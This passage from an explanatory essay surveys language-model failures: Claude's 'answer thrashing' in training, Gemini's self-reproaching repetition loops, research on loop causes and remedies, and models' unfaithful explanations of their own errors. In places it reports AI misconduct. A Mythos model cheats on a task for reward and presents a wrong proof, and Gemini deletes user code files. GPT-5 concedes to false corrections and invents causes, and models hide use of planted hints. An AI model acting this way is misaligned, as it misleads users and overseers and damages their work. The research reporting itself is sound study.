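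The question rests on the *false premise* that the saying exists. The theory of one-off facts doesn't apply directly, because the saying has no meaning that more training text could have supplied. But the answer comes from the same tendency to continue text plausibly. Text that asks what a saying means usually goes on to explain it, and people seldom ask about sayings that nobody uses.

A check that flags unfamiliar names like "Michael Batkin" may not help much either, because "lick", "badger" and "twice" are ordinary words in a sentence that sounds like a proverb. The model would have to detect that the whole phrase is unfamiliar. Nobody seems to have traced this inside AI Overviews, so the comparison with Claude's circuit is only a suggestion.

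Google told Wired that for nonsensical or false-premise searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available. That explains why the searches returned something, but not why the overview presented a guess as an established meaning. The guess is reasonable, and a person asked to interpret the badger phrase might well make the same one, but they would probably add that they had never heard the phrase.

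A fair test would mix invented sayings with real but rare ones. A model that labeled every unfamiliar saying as invented would be right about the invented ones and wrong about the rest, just as a model that always advises driving passes the car wash question. The examples from April 2025 also predate AI Overviews' move to Gemini 3, so they are weak evidence of how the feature handles such searches now.

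## A model that computes 24 and writes 48

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out the right answer to a geometry problem and then written another number. This differs from inventing a stranger's birthday, because the model had the right answer. Anthropic calls the behaviour "answer thrashing" and described it in the model's system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. It found a number of cases while reviewing training transcripts, and had seen the same thing in Claude Opus 4.5.

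The problem is to find the area of a triangle. The model reduces it to the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area, so S is 24. In its reasoning, the model first writes that S is 48 and adds a tick. It then does the multiplication, gets 24, and gives 48 as its final answer. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and soon writes 48 again. After more corrections, some of them in capital letters, it writes "I think a demon has possessed me". In its reply, the last line of working correctly gives 24, but the answer in the box is 48.

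### A wrong answer key

When developers train a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, a program typically compares the model's final answer with an answer key and rewards a match. The key for this problem was wrong, and the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong keys, though it doesn't give a percentage.

Such a reward teaches the model to write 48 whenever it meets this problem, whatever its working shows. When the model later reasons through the problem, the multiplication in the text favours "24" as the next token, while the memorised answer favours "48". The winner can depend on the place in the text. Suppose the memorised answer always gives "48" a score of 5. Right after "(−12)(−2) =", the multiplication might give "24" a score of 8, and at temperature 1 the model would write 24 about 95% of the time. After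 "The answer is", the multiplication is further away and might give "24" a score of only 3. The model would then write 48 about 88% of the time. (These scores are invented.)

Once "48" is in the text, the network can easily detect that it contradicts the working, so the model retracts it. Something similar happens after each wrong emoji in the seahorse loop, but in that case the vocabulary has no correct token. Here the model can write "24", and does so several times.

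The faulty key may also have reinforced the thrashing. The boxed answer matched the key, so if the key was still in use, this reply earned a reward. Training would then have made the whole reply more likely, including the complaints.

### Tracing the 48

Anthropic examined the transcript with two tools. The first, an *attribution graph*, maps which of a network's internal features contributed to an output and what activated those features. (A feature is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that tends to stand for one recognisable thing.) Anthropic used it to trace the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem. The second, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal state in words. Given the state at one token of the problem, the oracle described a classic geometry problem and added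 that "the standard answer is 48".

The timing is the most informative part of this evidence, because nothing would point to 48 before the arithmetic began if it were only an arithmetic slip. The oracle's description is weaker evidence, since an oracle is also a language model and can confabulate, but it is unlikely to have produced 48 by chance.

Neither tool shows where the memory came from. If the problem really is a classic, the pretraining data may have included a wrong solution, and the answer key may come from the same source. Researchers could check this by looking for the feature in copies of the model saved at different points in training.

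Anthropic also doesn't report switching the "say 48" feature off. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which invented a career for Michael Batkin when they activated its "known answer" components. If the explanation for thrashing is right, suppressing the "say 48" feature should make Opus 4.6 write 24. A simpler test would be to change the numbers in the problem so that the area is 30 and see whether the model still writes 48.

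### Wrong words in code

In April 2026, Anthropic reported more thrashing in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model would try to write one word, write a different one, notice, and fail again. Some cases involved variable names in code, which no answer key specifies. Anthropic therefore adopted a broader explanation, that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, not just memorised answers.

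*Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the system card, quotes two examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" when its reasoning supported 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault" when trying to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty", and commented "I literally cannot help myself". Both names begin with "Use" and contain "Default", so the model may have substituted a familiar name for a similar one it had seen less often. This is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't report tracing these cases as it traced the 48.

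The model recovered in most cases. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with nothing in it.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for that model. Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in an ordinary pilot of Opus 4.6, and it expected thrashing to be very rare in real use of both models. This expectation makes sense for wrong answer keys, because most users' problems were never in the training set. It is less obvious for variable names, which come up whenever someone asks for code.

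### Panic, frustration and "sorry"

Anthropic also searched Opus 4.6 for features related to emotion. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that splits a model's internal numbers into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

One feature, related to panic and anxiety, was active during thrashing and in many other long chains of thought, including ones that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, not counting activations that looked spurious. Another feature, active in many thrashing transcripts, represents self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping. That fits the model's claim that its "fingers are possessed", since people who write the wrong number often blame their typing.

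The third feature, related to frustration, was active in some thrashing episodes and when the model was simply stuck. In one transcript, the model tries to evaluate an integral *I*, but its algebra reduces to *I* = *I*. It writes "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then calls the integral's symmetry amazing.

The panic feature's 0.5% rate is about 15 times the rate of thrashing implied by the April estimates, so most episodes with the feature weren't thrashing. The feature is also active in calm reasoning, so it doesn't merely respond to cries of "AAGGH" already in the text. But researchers chose the label "panic" after looking at the words the feature promotes and the passages that activate it most. In calm reasoning, it might represent something milder, such as a problem that is taking too long.

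For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured a larger set of emotions and averaged the results over 40 examples of thrashing. Measures for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

According to *Section 5*, from the same set of notes, Anthropic derived these measures from the network's internal state as it processed synthetic stories. A measure built this way may respond to any emotion the text describes, no matter whose it is. Anthropic could test this by pasting a thrashing transcript into a user's message and asking the model to proofread it. If the measures rose in the same way, they would be little evidence of the model's own condition.

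Two longer episodes show what the measures track. In one, Mythos Preview was using a software tool to answer a simple question. The tool returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to get around the fault. The "desperate" measure rose gradually, and the model wrote the comment "This is getting desperate" into its code. The "sorry" measure rose toward the end, as the model repeatedly redrafted an apology.

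In the other episode, someone asked the model to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. "Desperate" rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial case in which some variables are zero. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented its final proof, which was wrong. The measures therefore seem to track how the model is treating its situation, not how well it is doing. They are still useful, but they do not establish that the model feels anything.

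### Models that can't decide

Anthropic's system cards also describe a related behaviour, in which the model repeatedly reverses its decisions. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) notes that Opus 4.7 had done this too, and includes a transcript about whether a program should support addresses ending in ".local". The model gives a final decision, reverses it, gives another that is "FINAL (for real)", swears, and ends with the decision it started from.

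Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a probability problem for which the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. The model switched answers 30 times before committing to one.

These transcripts closely resemble thrashing but have a different cause. Opus 4.6 had computed that the area was 24 and failed to write it, whereas Opus 5 had not settled on an answer. Correcting an answer key would stop the thrashing, but Opus 5's problem calls for a clearer question or a model that can respond that both readings are reasonable.

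| Model | Behaviour in training | Estimated share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer thrashing | About 0.03% (derived) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Answer thrashing | About 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | At least ten reversals of an answer | Over 10% early on |
| Claude Opus 5 | At least ten reversals of an answer | Never above 4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Strong expressed distress | 0.4% at its peak |
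| Claude Opus 5 | Strong expressed distress | 0.2% at its peak |

The last four figures are peaks from post-training, so they overstate how often the finished models do this. In Opus 4.8, both the reversals and the outbursts became rarer during training. Anthropic believes the decline was real, since nothing in the training directly penalised the model for expressing frustration. Such a penalty might only have taught it to stop expressing it. Training could still have reduced the expression indirectly, for example if shorter reasoning earned more reward.

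Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports more frequent outbursts without unusual indecision. In June, Anthropic was still unsure what caused them.

The same card describes an exception to the pattern that thrashing occurs only in training. Anthropic had built a safeguard that altered Mythos 5's capabilities while it was running, to limit help with developing advanced language models. Early prototypes of the safeguard made deployed copies of the model fail repeatedly in their reasoning, and the copies showed apparent distress that resembled thrashing. The launched version did not increase distress, and Anthropic soon replaced it with one that passes such requests to a less capable model. The prototypes' effect bears on the cause of thrashing, because interfering with the network's computation had a similar effect to training it on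 a wrong answer.

Distress in ordinary use seems to be rare and mostly has simpler causes. Anthropic used a program to grade about 40,000 conversations with Opus 5 on its chat site. It found negative emotion in the model's responses in 3.8% of them, the highest share among its recent models. Failed tasks accounted for 94% of these cases, and abusive users for most of the rest.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model expressed slightly less distress during post-training than other recent models did. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the November model. The April estimate still seems to be the latest published rate for thrashing itself.

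### Could thrashing be bad for the model?

Anthropic reports these episodes under model welfare, the question of whether things can go well or badly for an AI system from its own point of view. It considered thrashing more concerning than the other finding from its review of Opus 4.6's training, that the model sometimes avoided tedious work such as long manual counts.

When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 before release, one copy argued that thrashing is a plausible source of bad experience, if the model has experiences at all. It based this on the structure of the situation, "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". The argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how distressed the transcripts sound, since a model can learn to write "AAGGH" from people who were upset.

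The claim that something "external" to the model's reasoning overrides it is a weak point, because the same network produces both the memorised 48 and the multiplication. Similarly, someone who writes last year's date in January out of habit still knows the right year, and is at most annoyed by the mistake. Unlike Opus 4.6, however, that person usually gets it right on the second try.

The model's opinion is also poor evidence about its experience, because a model that has learned what to say about itself would give the same answers whether or not it felt anything. Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15–20% chance of being conscious and was unsure where that estimate came from. Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's frequent statements of uncertainty about its experiences partly to training data about its character. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, interviewed the same model 259 times and found that its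 views closely matched the description of Claude's nature in Anthropic's constitution.

Judging welfare from the tone of a transcript has a similar problem. Anthropic acknowledges that this method assumes the tone reflects the model's real states and that those states matter roughly as they would in a person. Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's favourable results come from metrics and test answers, and that it seems better than earlier models at giving answers that score well on such tests.

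Anthropic has a reason to reduce thrashing even if these questions remain unsettled. In some Mythos Preview episodes, measures such as "desperate" rose before the model cheated on a task to earn its reward. Signs of distress also helped the company find badly framed tasks in its training set.

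## Answers that repeat until they are cut off

In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini produced outbursts while working for users that were much like those in Anthropic's training transcripts. The best-known one ended in a repetition loop. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* reconstructs that case from the model's log. A Reddit user had left Gemini running in the code editor Cursor to fix a compiler bug. Gemini first wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic". After two more failures it called itself "an absolute fool", and over more than 20 further attempts it described itself as "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". In its final report, it called itself a disgrace to its profession, family, species, planet and eventually "all possible and impossible universes", and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

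The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates reports of this kind to between June and early August 2025. In one June case, Gemini wrote that it could "no longer be trusted" and deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*.

### What Google said, and where the self-reproach came from

On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, called the behaviour "an annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that Google was working on a fix. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes a later statement from a Google DeepMind spokesperson, who said the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that recent updates had already addressed it. That figure is an upper limit, but even 0.1 percent of traffic would be a great many conversations. Google doesn't seem to have published a cause.

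A looping bug could explain why Gemini repeats a sentence, but not why the sentence is "I am a disgrace". PC Gamer suggests that Gemini learned the tone from programmers' despairing online posts about their own bugs. The wording probably does come from such posts, but other companies train on similar text and their models rarely write this way.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, compared expressed frustration across nine models. They gave each model a task, often a number puzzle with no solution, and rejected every answer for three to eight turns. A judge model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or higher more than 70% of the time. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding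 inability" to solve a puzzle but, unlike Gemma, never became incoherent.

The researchers then compared models before and after post-training by having them continue the same half-finished replies. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration. Post-training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. This is evidence against PC Gamer's explanation, at least for Gemma. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Gemini because Google keeps its weights private.

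Soligo and colleagues easily changed Gemma's tone by training it on 280 pairs of replies, one calm and one frustrated, to favour the calm one. The share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. They warn that in more capable models, such training might remove the expression of frustration without removing its cause. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026) could not provoke the same behaviour in a newer Gemma, so Google may have since dealt with the problem.

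### How each repetition makes the next one likelier

More generally, a model trained to predict text learns that text which has already repeated itself several times usually keeps repeating, so it continues the repetition.

Suppose one text in 1,000 is "stuck" and repeats the same sentence forever, while in all other texts each sentence has a 10% chance of repeating the one before it. A repetition is then ten times as likely in a stuck text, so each one multiplies by ten the odds that the text is stuck. A model that has learned these invented rates perfectly would give the following probabilities.

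| Copies of the sentence so far | Chance that the text is stuck | Chance of another copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 9% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 91% | 92% |
| 6 | 99% | 99% |

The chance of another copy hardly changes at first, then jumps from 18% to 92% within two repetitions. Even so, this model would loop endlessly only about once in 1,000 times, the same rate as in its training text.

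Endless loops become much more common when something else causes the first few repetitions. If a difficult problem raised the chance of each of the first three repetitions to 50%, one reply in eight would reach four copies of the sentence. Half of those would never stop, so about 6% of replies would loop forever, up from 0.1%.

Temperature also affects whether a loop continues. After six copies, the chance of another is about 99% at temperature 1. If we treat the choice as a single draw between repeating and moving on, that chance falls to 91% at temperature 2 and rises to 99.99% at 0.5. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable option, so a loop never ends once the chance of another copy passes 50%.

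### Why loops faded and came back

The problem is older than chat models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) credit Holtzman and colleagues (2020) with drawing wide attention to it under the name "neural text degeneration" (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*). Models of the time, such as GPT-2, wrote generic and repetitive text when the program sampled at a low temperature or searched for the most probable continuation. Later research found that models repeat themselves more when their training text is more repetitive. Looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved the example conversations used in post-training. The invented model above would also be slower to start looping if fewer texts were stuck. If only one text in a million were, it would take three more repetitions to reach the same odds.

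Looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They used six temperatures from 0 to 1 and 20 responses per problem, and counted a response as looping if it contained any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times.

| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
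|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Raising the temperature removed most of the loops. The ordinary chat versions of the Qwen and Phi-4 models barely looped even at temperature 0, probably because they had been trained on less of the restating and backtracking common in reasoning text.

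The last three rows compare QwQ-32B with the two OpenThinker3 models, which learned by imitating its written reasoning. A perfect copy would loop as often as its teacher, so the difference between 4% and 30% must come from errors in what the smaller model learned. OpenThinker3 1.5B also looped more on harder problems, with loops in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

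The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences announcing it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Difficult steps don't explain these loops.

### A maze that isolates the causes

Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial maze task to see how errors in learning turn into loops. The maze has a start and a junction with five paths out of it, one of which ends at the goal. The network receives a list of all the connections and then writes a walk through the maze. In the training walks, each move goes one step toward the goal 70% of the time and jumps back to the start 30% of the time, somewhat as a reasoning model makes progress or starts over.

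Most moves are easy to learn because there is only one way forward. At the junction, though, the network has to learn which of the five paths leads to the goal. If it can't, the best it can do in training is to divide the 70% probability of going forward equally among the paths, giving each 14%. Jumping back to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so the network gives it a higher probability than any other single move, even though going forward is more than twice as common in the training walks. In general, if the easy move has probability *p* and the network can't tell *n* hard moves apart, each hard move gets (1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows.

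At temperature 0, the trained network kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.48% of mazes, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter paths, which make the right choice at the junction easier to learn, it almost never looped.

A higher temperature reduces looping here without fixing its cause. When the training walks also explored wrong paths, raising the temperature to 1 got the network out of most loops, but it still gave the right path too little probability. Its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the length limit 72% of the time, while a perfect learner nearly always would. The real models behaved similarly. Even at temperatures where the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped, they wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

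The researchers found a second cause by making every move easy. In these walks, the network picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a 20% probability. The trained network was off by only a few percentage points, but it tended to favour the same path on every return. At temperature 0 it kept going back to that path, about 12 times on average, and found the goal in 44% of mazes. At every higher temperature tested, it found the goal about 99% of the time. Its walks at temperature 1 were no longer than they should be, so raising the temperature fixes the looping when the errors are this small.

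Both patterns resemble loops in OpenThinker3 1.5B. On one problem, about sorting pairs of letters, the model kept restating that a pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from the model and 50 from its teacher. GPT-5 found a useful insight in one of the model's continuations and in 34 of the teacher's. On another problem, the model moved forward but made the same mistake each time and returned to the same contradiction. Two examples are weak evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that real reasoning has many more possible moves than a maze.

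They also used the maze to test the reinforcement described earlier. When one training walk in 1,000 did nothing but loop, the network's probability of going back rose toward 100% as it looped. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant. A very small amount of repetitive training text is therefore enough to make a loop hard to leave, at least in a small network. (The researchers retrained these networks after finding a software error. The figures here are the corrected ones, and the main conclusions did not change.)

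### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test meant to provoke loops. It has 700 problems in seven groups of 100. Three groups ask for long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four contain logic puzzles, route planning and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks one at a time.

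The researchers distinguish *numerical loops*, in which digits repeat, from *statement loops*, in which sentences do. The table gives the share of LoopBench responses with each kind at three temperatures. (The researchers loosened another sampling limit along with the temperature.)

| Model | Numerical loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Statement loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 31% / 17% / 15% | 61% / 45% / 4% |
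| Phi-4-reasoning | 20% / 28% / 39% | 33% / 13% / 9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% / 26% / 18% | 8% / 4% / 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct (no reasoning mode) | 50% / 25% / 19% | 1% / 1% / under 1% |

Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models, and a high temperature removes most of them. Numerical loops also occur in ordinary models and persist at temperature 1. In Phi-4-reasoning, they became more common as the temperature rose. The commercial models looped less often. With reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of the problems, nearly always on digits.

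The looping rates for numerical problems are probably too high, however. The researchers count more than 500 repeating digits as a loop because, they say, no problem requires that many. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. That root is exactly 9,999, so the rule would count the correct answer, which ends in 700 zeros, as a loop. It isn't clear how many of the arithmetic problems have this flaw.

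Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' own results, larger models looped less within the family that both groups tested. At the lowest temperature, the distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped on 92%, 76% and 67% of the problems. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose slightly with size. Larger size therefore seems to reduce looping in some families but not others, and comparisons across families also reflect differences in training.

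### From an impasse to a loop

Statement loops usually begin with what Duan and colleagues call an impasse. The model can't solve the problem but keeps making new attempts, introduced by words such as "But" and "Wait". These attempts have different wording but nearly the same content. The researchers sorted the sentences of looping responses into 200 groups by the model's internal state and found that responses were already cycling through the same few groups before any sentence repeated word for word.

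Gemini's log follows the same order. The model first wrote many sentences about being a disgrace, each with a different ending, and then repeated one of them word for word.

A model can get stuck because the question has no solution. One LoopBench sample is to find the shortest route across a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), changing one coordinate by one at each step. Apart from the start and the goal, the route may not touch a point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each step changes the sum by exactly one, so every route has to pass through a point with a sum of 3, which is forbidden. A good answer would point this out, but a model that assumes a route exists can search forever. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* for developers likewise lists a model that "gets stuck on a request that it can't resolve" as a cause of repetitive text.

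A numerical loop can begin with a correct repeating pattern, such as a row of zeros in a long calculation. The pattern soon fills the most recent part of the text.

Once repetition starts, the network's *attention* mechanism may help maintain it. Attention determines how strongly the network draws on each earlier token when it computes the next. In the models that Duan and colleagues examined, attention was concentrated on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern they describe as a V shape. When the recent tokens are all repetitions, the network draws mostly on those and assigns a higher probability to repeating them. The original question, which might lead to a different answer, gets little attention. This explanation is plausible and fits the rising probabilities, but Duan and colleagues observed the attention pattern without altering it, so they haven't shown that it sustains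 the loop.

### Catching a loop early

Because the model's internal state changes before its words repeat, a program with access to that state can give a warning. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score *x*, which is higher when the internal state resembles that of a loop. The program then keeps a running total *S*:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *r*)

Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. One unusual sentence raises the total, but the normal sentences after it bring the total back down. A series of unusual sentences keeps pushing it up, and the program raises an alarm once the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

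Across eight models, the program caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before they began, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. This rate would be a serious problem in practice because most responses don't loop, though the researchers describe it as low. For Qwen3 8B, the program caught 64% of loops and raised false alarms on 30% of normal responses. If 100 of 1,000 responses were going to loop, which is about this model's rate on LoopBench, the program would raise 64 correct alarms and 270 false ones. On everyday questions, where loops are much rarer, nearly all alarms would be false.

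When the program detects a loop, it can insert a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." After this intervention, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B finished its reasoning within about 4,000 tokens in 80% of statement loops, and in 88% when the program intervened at the early warning. For numerical loops, the rates ranged from 58% to 80% across 11 models. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right. On the impossible grid puzzle, forcing a conclusion could lead the model to invent a route instead of looping.

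### What other remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly advises developers to keep the default of 1.0, because lower settings may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Developers used to lower the temperature when they wanted precise answers. The advice no longer applies to some newer models. According to Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, these two models accept requests that include a temperature but ignore the value.

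A *repetition penalty* lowers the score of every token that is already in the text, usually by dividing it by a fixed number. Suppose "that" has a score of 6 and "thus" has a score of 5. If "that" has already appeared, a penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to 4.6, below that of "thus". *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a penalty of 1.30 turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases and left code unaffected, but the researchers don't consider it reliable because its side effects depend on the model and the task. A mild penalty doesn't eliminate looping either, since the looping rates for open models in LoopBench were measured with a penalty of 1.1 already in place.

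The same paper distinguishes tight loops, which repeat the same output, from soft loops, in which a model keeps numbering the items of a list but gives the same answer for each. It proposes small changes to the weights of individual neurons that contribute to the loop, instead of penalizing repeated words. This doesn't change the scores of words that repeat normally, but someone has to find the right neurons first.

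One more selective penalty, called DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), targets only tokens that would extend a sequence already in the text, so it spares common words. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (October 2026) reports a blind spot in DRY.

*LoopGuard* (2026) tries to break the cycle that Duan and colleagues think sustains a loop, in which repeated text draws the model's attention back to itself. As a model writes, it keeps the internal results for earlier tokens in a cache, which attention reads from. LoopGuard changes this cache while the model is writing. Because it interferes with the proposed mechanism directly, it comes closer to testing Duan and colleagues' explanation than their observations do.

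All of these remedies apply to a finished model. Pipis and colleagues would prefer to correct the errors in training, and they did this for the second cause in the maze. They changed the training walks so that each path the network had already tried became 10 percentage points less likely. After this training, the network never repeated a path at temperature 0 and always found the goal. For real models, they suggest adding brief hints to the teacher's reasoning at the steps a student finds hard, but haven't tested this.

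Developers who use a commercial model can do little beyond changing the prompt. Google suggests adding instructions such as "Don't repeat yourself" and advises against telling a reasoning model how to think through a problem, but gives no figures for how well these measures work. The triggers it lists for repetition include ordinary tasks such as formatting a table, where the model may keep writing hyphens to line up the columns.

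Such loops continued after the 2025 fix. A user reported in a post on Google's developer forum, titled *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, that 3–5% of the model's responses to logic and coding problems looped until they reached the token limit. In one of them, the model checked its solution against 67,108,863, then 67,108,864, and so on, and never gave an answer. The rate is one user's estimate for one set of problems. Nobody seems to have published loop rates for the leading models of late 2026, and the commercial models in LoopBench's results are from 2025.

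## What models say when asked why they erred

When users ask a model why it gave a wrong or looping reply, it nearly always gives a reason. But the model generates this reason as new text, which need not come from the calculation that caused the error. In several cases, researchers and reporters have shown that the reason did not come from that calculation.

### States with an "r"

Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine* describes an August 2025 conversation in which a reporter asked the newly released GPT-5 how many US states have an "r" in their names. GPT-5 correctly answered 21, but its list wrongly included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota. When the reporter asked why Minnesota was there, GPT-5 correctly admitted the mistake, calling it "a straight-up goof", but then lowered the total to 20, which was wrong.

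The reporter then tried to mislead GPT-5 by asking why it had listed Vermont. The model replied "Good catch again" but correctly kept Vermont on the list. It conceded only when the reporter said that Vermont has no "r", and then blamed a "phantom letter" moment in which "my brain swore" the letter was there. It also agreed that Oregon has no "r", and claimed that this becomes clear "when you check letter by letter".

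These explanations cannot be accurate, because GPT-5 had made no mistake about either state. Checking "Oregon" letter by letter would have revealed the "r".

GPT-5 resisted the suggestion that Alaska has an "r". It listed the letters of the name and held its position through three more challenges. For Oregon, it had only claimed to check the letters. But in the same exchange, it wrongly added Washington and Wisconsin to the states with an "r".

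This was one conversation with a reporter who was trying to cause errors, so we can't infer from it how often models do this. GPT-5 also failed in two separate ways, first by giving in to a user who contradicted it, and then by inventing a cause for an error it had not made.

### Carrying the one

The only reason we know the explanation in the Gizmodo case was false is that there was no error to explain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares an explanation with the calculation itself. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, then traced which internal components had produced its answer, 95.

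They found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but it isn't the one the researchers had found inside the network.

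Causal evidence also supports the last-digit path. The same component is active when the model fills in the year of a certain journal citation, where the year depends on a similar sum. Replacing the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to add without a guide, because no text describes how a neural network does it. Training rewarded correct sums and humanlike explanations, but didn't require the explanations to match the model's method. So the model can give a false explanation for a correct answer as easily as for a wrong one.

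Steps that a model writes *before* its answer may also misrepresent how the model reached it. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal components that matched its written steps. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps leading to it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from other research, in which models used hints planted in the prompt but mentioned them in their reasoning in only a minority of cases.

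### How far the comparison with people goes

Healthy people also invent reasons for what they do. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) summarises the best-known study, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people gave plausible but incorrect reasons for preferring one item over another.

Two later lines of research show this more starkly. Split-brain patients have had the main connection between the two halves of their brain cut, usually to treat epilepsy. When the half that doesn't control speech starts an action, the patient may still confidently explain it. In choice-blindness experiments, a participant picks one of two photographs of faces, and the researcher secretly swaps it for the other. Many participants don't notice and give reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

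In all these cases, the speaker lacks access to the real cause and gives the kind of reason people usually give. But a person who does this is at least guessing about a human mind. Someone who claims to have carried the one probably did, because most people learn to add that way. Claude's explanation also describes how people add well, but Claude adds differently, so common sense about people is a poor guide to what it did.

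A researcher can rerun the same conversation with a single number inside the model changed and see whether the model's explanation changes too, which isn't possible with a person.

### An explanation that anyone could give

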